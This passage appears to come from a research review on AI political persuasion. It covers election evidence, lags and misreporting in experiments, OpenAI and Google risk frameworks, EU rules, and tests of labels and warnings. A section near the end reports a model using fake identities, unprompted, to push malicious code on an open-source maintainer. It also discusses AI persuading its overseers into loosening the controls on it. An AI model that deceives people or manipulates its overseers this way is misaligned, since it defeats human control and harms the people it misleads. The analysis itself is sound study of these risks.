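Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, there should be signs of it by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans did about 90% of this spending. Successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, but they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Covert influence operations from abroad did no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

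His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants volunteer their attention and read long, dense messages from a source they have no particular reason to distrust. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts the experimental results but regards being persuasive as the easy part and getting people's attention as the main obstacle. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots outside experiments.

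The evidence on exposure supports them. With response rates of around 1%, a large effect per conversation shrinks to almost nothing per voter, even if the survey results are correct.

The election results are much weaker evidence. Most of the $187 million paid for advertisements that campaigns made with AI, rather than for conversations with a model. Using AI to make a video cheaply doesn't make it more persuasive, and political advertisements have small effects anyway. There was also no comparison group, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the spending. A polling error of four points can hide nearly any effect that a texting campaign could plausibly have. The failed influence operations show that producing text in bulk doesn't produce an audience, but those in OpenAI's first report used models from 2024 or earlier.

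Others think the use of AI persuasion has only begun. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that elections were "potentially entering uncharted territory" because AI could respond to voters in real time and at scale. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that voters who get one of its texts can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign.

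The stronger argument for future effects is that voters have started to seek out chatbots themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Because she had asked the question herself, no campaign had to get her attention. Conversations like hers resemble the survey experiments more than campaign texts do, but the experiments tested models that had been instructed to promote a candidate, and as far as the article shows, nobody had given Claude such an instruction.

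Small effects would also be hard to detect. The Wisconsin campaign's 500 hypothetical converts are 0.045% of the people it texted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small in how people vote, researchers would need roughly 20 million voters in each group, several times the population of Wisconsin. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against large swings, but researchers can't use it to tell whether a texting campaign won 500 votes or none.

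Campaigns could test this far more cheaply by randomizing voters after they reply. Half of the 10,000 people in Wisconsin could have had a persuasive conversation and the other half a neutral one. If all of them had answered a later survey, the comparison could have reliably detected a difference in support of about 3 percentage points, enough to find an effect as large as Chen and colleagues assumed.

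## How the results entered AI risk assessments

AI companies and regulators had to decide how seriously to take persuasion by language models before anyone could measure its effect on an election. Randomized experiments were some of the best evidence available. But journals published the results about a year after the experiments, and press coverage sometimes misstated them.

### The delay between experiment and journal

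| Experiment | Data collected | Journal publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored messages by GPT-4 | July 2023 | PNAS, June 2024 |
| Debates with GPT-4 | December 2023 to April 2024 | *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025 |
| GPT-4 messages and conversations | May 2024 | PNAS, May 2025 |
| AI telephone calls | May and June 2025 | PNAS, 2026 |

In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o became clearly more persuasive within seven months, so current models probably have larger effects than those measured with GPT-4.

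The delay matters most for negative results. If GPT-4 could out-argue crowd workers in early 2024, later models very probably can too. But GPT-4's failure in July 2023 to write tailored messages that were more persuasive than generic ones doesn't show that later models would also fail. This negative result has held up fairly well in the *Science* experiments, but nobody could have known that in June 2024.

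Researchers can make results available sooner by releasing early versions, as Salvi and colleagues did in March 2024. Corrections take longer, and the team's came in September 2026, 29 months after the last debate. By then journalists had been repeating the now-withdrawn claim about personal data for over a year.

### Headlines and citations

Some of the confusion started with a press release from the publisher, Springer Nature, which appears in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* The release first says that language models were more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, but two paragraphs later it says they were "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". The 64.4% is the win rate derived from the 81.2% higher odds, not how much more persuasive GPT-4 was. People who debated a human moved away from their opponent's position on average, so an effect 64.4% larger would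 mean that people who debated GPT-4 moved even further away.

The headline of Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, quotes an interview with Francesco Salvi, one of the researchers, who also called the 64% "a landslide". The article reports the odds correctly and explains that the win rate leaves out ties. But GPT-4's opponents were crowd workers with a few minutes to type, not the best human persuaders, as "superhuman" suggests. Better evidence for the word came in 2026, when newer models beat champion debaters, though only in text conversations. Salvi was more careful elsewhere in the interview, calling it an open question whether GPT-4 would do as well in real online discussions.

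He also gave an example of how GPT-4 used the personal data. It presented universal basic income to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. This supports the team's idea that the data changed GPT-4's arguments rather than its style, but it doesn't show that the tailored arguments worked better.

Skeptics of AI persuasion can also leave out important assumptions. Simon repeats an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, and calls AI persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory. That comparison depends on the lowest expert estimate of how well advertisements work outside experiments.

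Researchers also cite the debate study for claims it only partly supports. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites it as evidence that "frontier models", the most advanced ones, can match or outperform human persuaders. GPT-4 did outperform humans in the study when it had personal data, but it was no longer a frontier model by August 2026. The paper's own chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5.6. The claim is probably true, but the experiments with debaters and canvassers are better evidence for it.

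*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites both the debate study and the PNAS experiments by Argyle and colleagues when describing concern that chatbots could sway voters on political issues. The PNAS experiments support this concern more directly because they included control groups that were not exposed to persuasion, while the debate study mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents.

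### Persuasion and manipulation

Policy documents often use "manipulation" where the experiments measured persuasion. Simon defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) uses "persuasion" for communication that misleads or manipulates, which Simon's definition excludes.

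According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), Carroll and colleagues linked manipulation by AI systems to incentives, intent, harm and covertness. These correspond roughly to whether the system has something to gain from influencing people, is trying to influence them, leaves them worse off, and hides what it is doing. An average change in opinion does not measure any of these. A chatbot that moves people 10 points with accurate statistics gets the same score as one that moves them 10 points with invented statistics.

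Some of the experiments included elements of manipulation. In the tailored-message study, for instance, the researchers told GPT-4 to pass as human and hide the tailoring. But readers might have changed their minds because the argument was good. To test whether the concealment mattered, the researchers would have had to compare these messages with ones that disclosed the tailoring.

Checking whether people end up with true or false beliefs is more informative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, lists as an open question whether AI systems are equally capable of producing both. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a partial answer. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who heard Claude's truthful arguments gave 41% fewer wrong answers, and those who heard its deceptive arguments gave 22% fewer right ones. Deception changed more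 answers overall, but only because there were more right answers to overturn. Proportionally, Claude was better at correcting people than at misleading them. This may not apply to political questions, where people often can't check the answer and may not agree on what it is.

If a model attempts manipulation and fails, an experiment on opinion change would record no effect. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures efficacy, or how well a model's manipulation works, separately from propensity, or how readily the model attempts it. Its researchers randomly assign people to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction, then measure their attitudes and behavior. Developers can then see whether they need to stop a model from manipulating people on its own initiative or stop users from instructing it to.

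### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version included persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. None of the experiments found an effect close to this.

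OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what 2021 tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but did not go through them one by one. It considers many of the challenges persuasion poses a matter for society as a whole, and deals with the rest through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

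The experiments partly support this decision. They show no direct path from a shift in policy opinions to thousands of deaths, and much of the shift fades within weeks. But a temporary shift can still cause irreversible harm, since an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. Difficulty of measurement is also a weak reason to exclude persuasion. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a risk such as a chemical attack. Yet Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a chatbot on 1,500 people in only six days. It is harder to estimate how much harm a given change in opinion would cause.

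Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion also requires a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Version 2 introduced "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI made nuclear weapons one of these categories and could have compromised by adding persuasion, but didn't. One form of persuasion remains in the framework, because the research category on long-range autonomy includes "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving access or help.

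OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. It defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference.

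OpenAI divides the other three risks into tiers of increasing capability, but has none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring can catch a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, which no experiment would reveal. But OpenAI would need a test such as a randomized experiment to find out before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

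The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI handles the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but the planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement doesn't mention persuasion.

### Google's capability level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

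The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published in April. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google describes this level as exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". A 10-point shift on a policy question might count as substantial, but the framework concerns high-stakes contexts, and most of the experiments used questions on which participants had nothing to lose.

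For models that reach this level, Google recommends moderately strict protection against theft. Its reasons for not going further are that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The field evidence fits the first reason, since campaigns have struggled to get people to talk to chatbots at all. Society's ability to defend itself depends on whether defenses such as labels and warnings work.

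Neither company cites the debate study or the PNAS papers in its passages on persuasion or manipulation. The experiments may still have influenced what the companies wrote, but the documents don't show that any particular result led to a decision.

### The EU code and the international reports

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risks. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They have to estimate how likely and severe it is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't.

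A company that signs the code therefore can't leave out manipulation, which is why OpenAI includes it in one framework but not the other. Under the code, model evaluations are also integral throughout a model's life, and companies are often expected to use at least state-of-the-art methods. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is hard to reconcile with that standard if randomized experiments are the state of the art for measuring persuasion. But nobody has established how a company should convert an experimental effect into an estimate of harm to society, so it isn't clear what a regulator could demand.

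Governments also rely on the International AI Safety Reports, first published in January 2025. According to the February 2026 edition, the focus has since shifted from broadcasting misleading content at scale to subtler forms of manipulation, such as flattery and emotional exploitation. One reason is that far more people now talk to chatbots, with ChatGPT's weekly users rising from 200 million to 700 million in a year. Most of the persuasion experiments address neither concern, because they test whether a model can persuade a stranger to adopt a policy position, not what happens to people who confide in a model for months.

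*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, gives the report's main findings on influence. AI-generated content measurably changes people's beliefs in experiments, and models with more computing power change them more, but there is little evidence of manipulation at scale. These claims match the research well, although the *Science* experiments suggest that post-training can matter more than computing power.

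The 2026 report also called for tests under realistic conditions, while noting that these raise ethical problems. Velez and colleagues attempted such a test in an eight-week field experiment, published nine months after the report, but they measured one kind of political opinion rather than emotional dependence.

### Persuading the people who oversee AI

Levy and colleagues are concerned about a much smaller audience than the electorate, namely the people who decide what permissions an AI system gets, whether its code is safe to use, and whether its developer should keep a safeguard. These people increasingly ask AI systems for help with such decisions. A model that could mislead them might weaken the controls on itself or other models without breaking any of them by technical means.

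There is some evidence that models will try to persuade people without being told to. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to convince the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to do this, according to Levy and colleagues. The attempt failed because people were vigilant. An opinion experiment couldn't have predicted it, because researchers in such experiments instruct the model to persuade and so can't learn whether it would do so unprompted.

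Levy and colleagues calculate the risk as

risk = how often a risky decision arises × chance of a harmful decision × damage it causes

Persuasion can produce a harmful decision only if the person discusses the matter with the AI, the AI attempts persuasion, and the attempt succeeds. Opinion experiments provide only indirect evidence about the last step and none about the first two. An overseer usually knows the subject, can check the model's claims and may need a colleague's approval, so the effect could be much smaller than on a crowd worker discussing an unfamiliar policy. A bad argument might even make an overseer more suspicious. On the other hand, an overseer may work with the same model every day and depend on it for information, while participants in the experiments usually had one short conversation.

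Averages are also less useful here. A shift of a fraction of a point across the population is a reasonable measure of influence on an election, which depends on many voters. But a safeguard may fail because one person makes the wrong decision once, and an average shift of 10 points on an opinion scale doesn't show how often that would happen. Evidence that AI can out-persuade champion debaters makes the concern more plausible but doesn't establish how likely such a failure is.

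Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to compare five ways AI persuasion might undermine human control. The eight considered most of them realistic but disagreed strongly about which were most dangerous. Those who gave lower estimates tended to stress practical obstacles, such as monitoring, and those who gave higher ones to assume that an AI had overcome them. Eight people are too few for a reliable forecast, but their disagreement shows that the existing data leave much unsettled. Tests with people who do this kind of work, on decisions with known right answers, would be more informative than further experiments on policy opinions.

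### Labels, disclosure and warnings

Labeling AI-generated text is the most common proposal for protecting the public. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The message was labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants believed the labels. The data are from 2024, and the topics, such as salaries for college athletes, were less polarizing.

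Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

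Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that can be given without knowing what a particular chatbot is doing. They told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the other. Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the model would take.

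The table shows how much each measure changed the shift in opinion compared with no disclosure or warning, in points out of 100:

| Measure | People in the experiment | Change in the shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a chatbot | 1,500 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.1 (90% interval) |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 1,500 | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
| General warning, housing policy | 1,992 | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
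| General warning, 15 questions | 1,216 | −3.2 | −6.5 to +0.04 |
| General warning and the model's side, 15 questions | 1,216 | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.06 |

The label on the chatbot probably had no effect because it gave people no new information. In each of the three groups, at least 98% of people correctly answered that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Labels could still be useful on social media, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post.

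Revealing the instructions cut the average shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. It also made people rate the conversation as more manipulative, find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Because the disclosure contained several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, so the reduction in points would probably be smaller on other topics. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, but in real life people could leave after seeing such a disclosure, which would protect them further.

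Across both of their experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It is fairly clear that warnings reduce persuasion, but the relative size of the reduction is less certain than this interval suggests. Measured in points, the pooled reduction was 2.06, while people who got no warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter rather than half. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.42 average is itself very imprecise (interval 0.5 to 16.3).

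Telling people which side the model would take didn't work significantly better than the general warning, but the experiment was too small to rule out an additional benefit of about 3 points. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that revealing a chatbot's instructions had a large effect.

Anyone can give the general warning, which is a practical advantage. Disclosure of intent requires the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, which people running a covert influence operation won't give. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audits, similar to the EU's rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors. That would constrain legitimate campaigns more than foreign propagandists. Either measure might also lose its effect as people get used to it.

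A warning can reduce persuasion without reducing manipulation. If a chatbot changes someone's mind with accurate facts, a warning that makes them ignore it leaves them worse informed. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI (−0.8 points out of 100, interval −2.4 to +0.7). But neither team tested whether people became better at telling accurate claims from false ones. An experiment could test this by having chatbots make both kinds of claims and checking which ones people believe after a warning.
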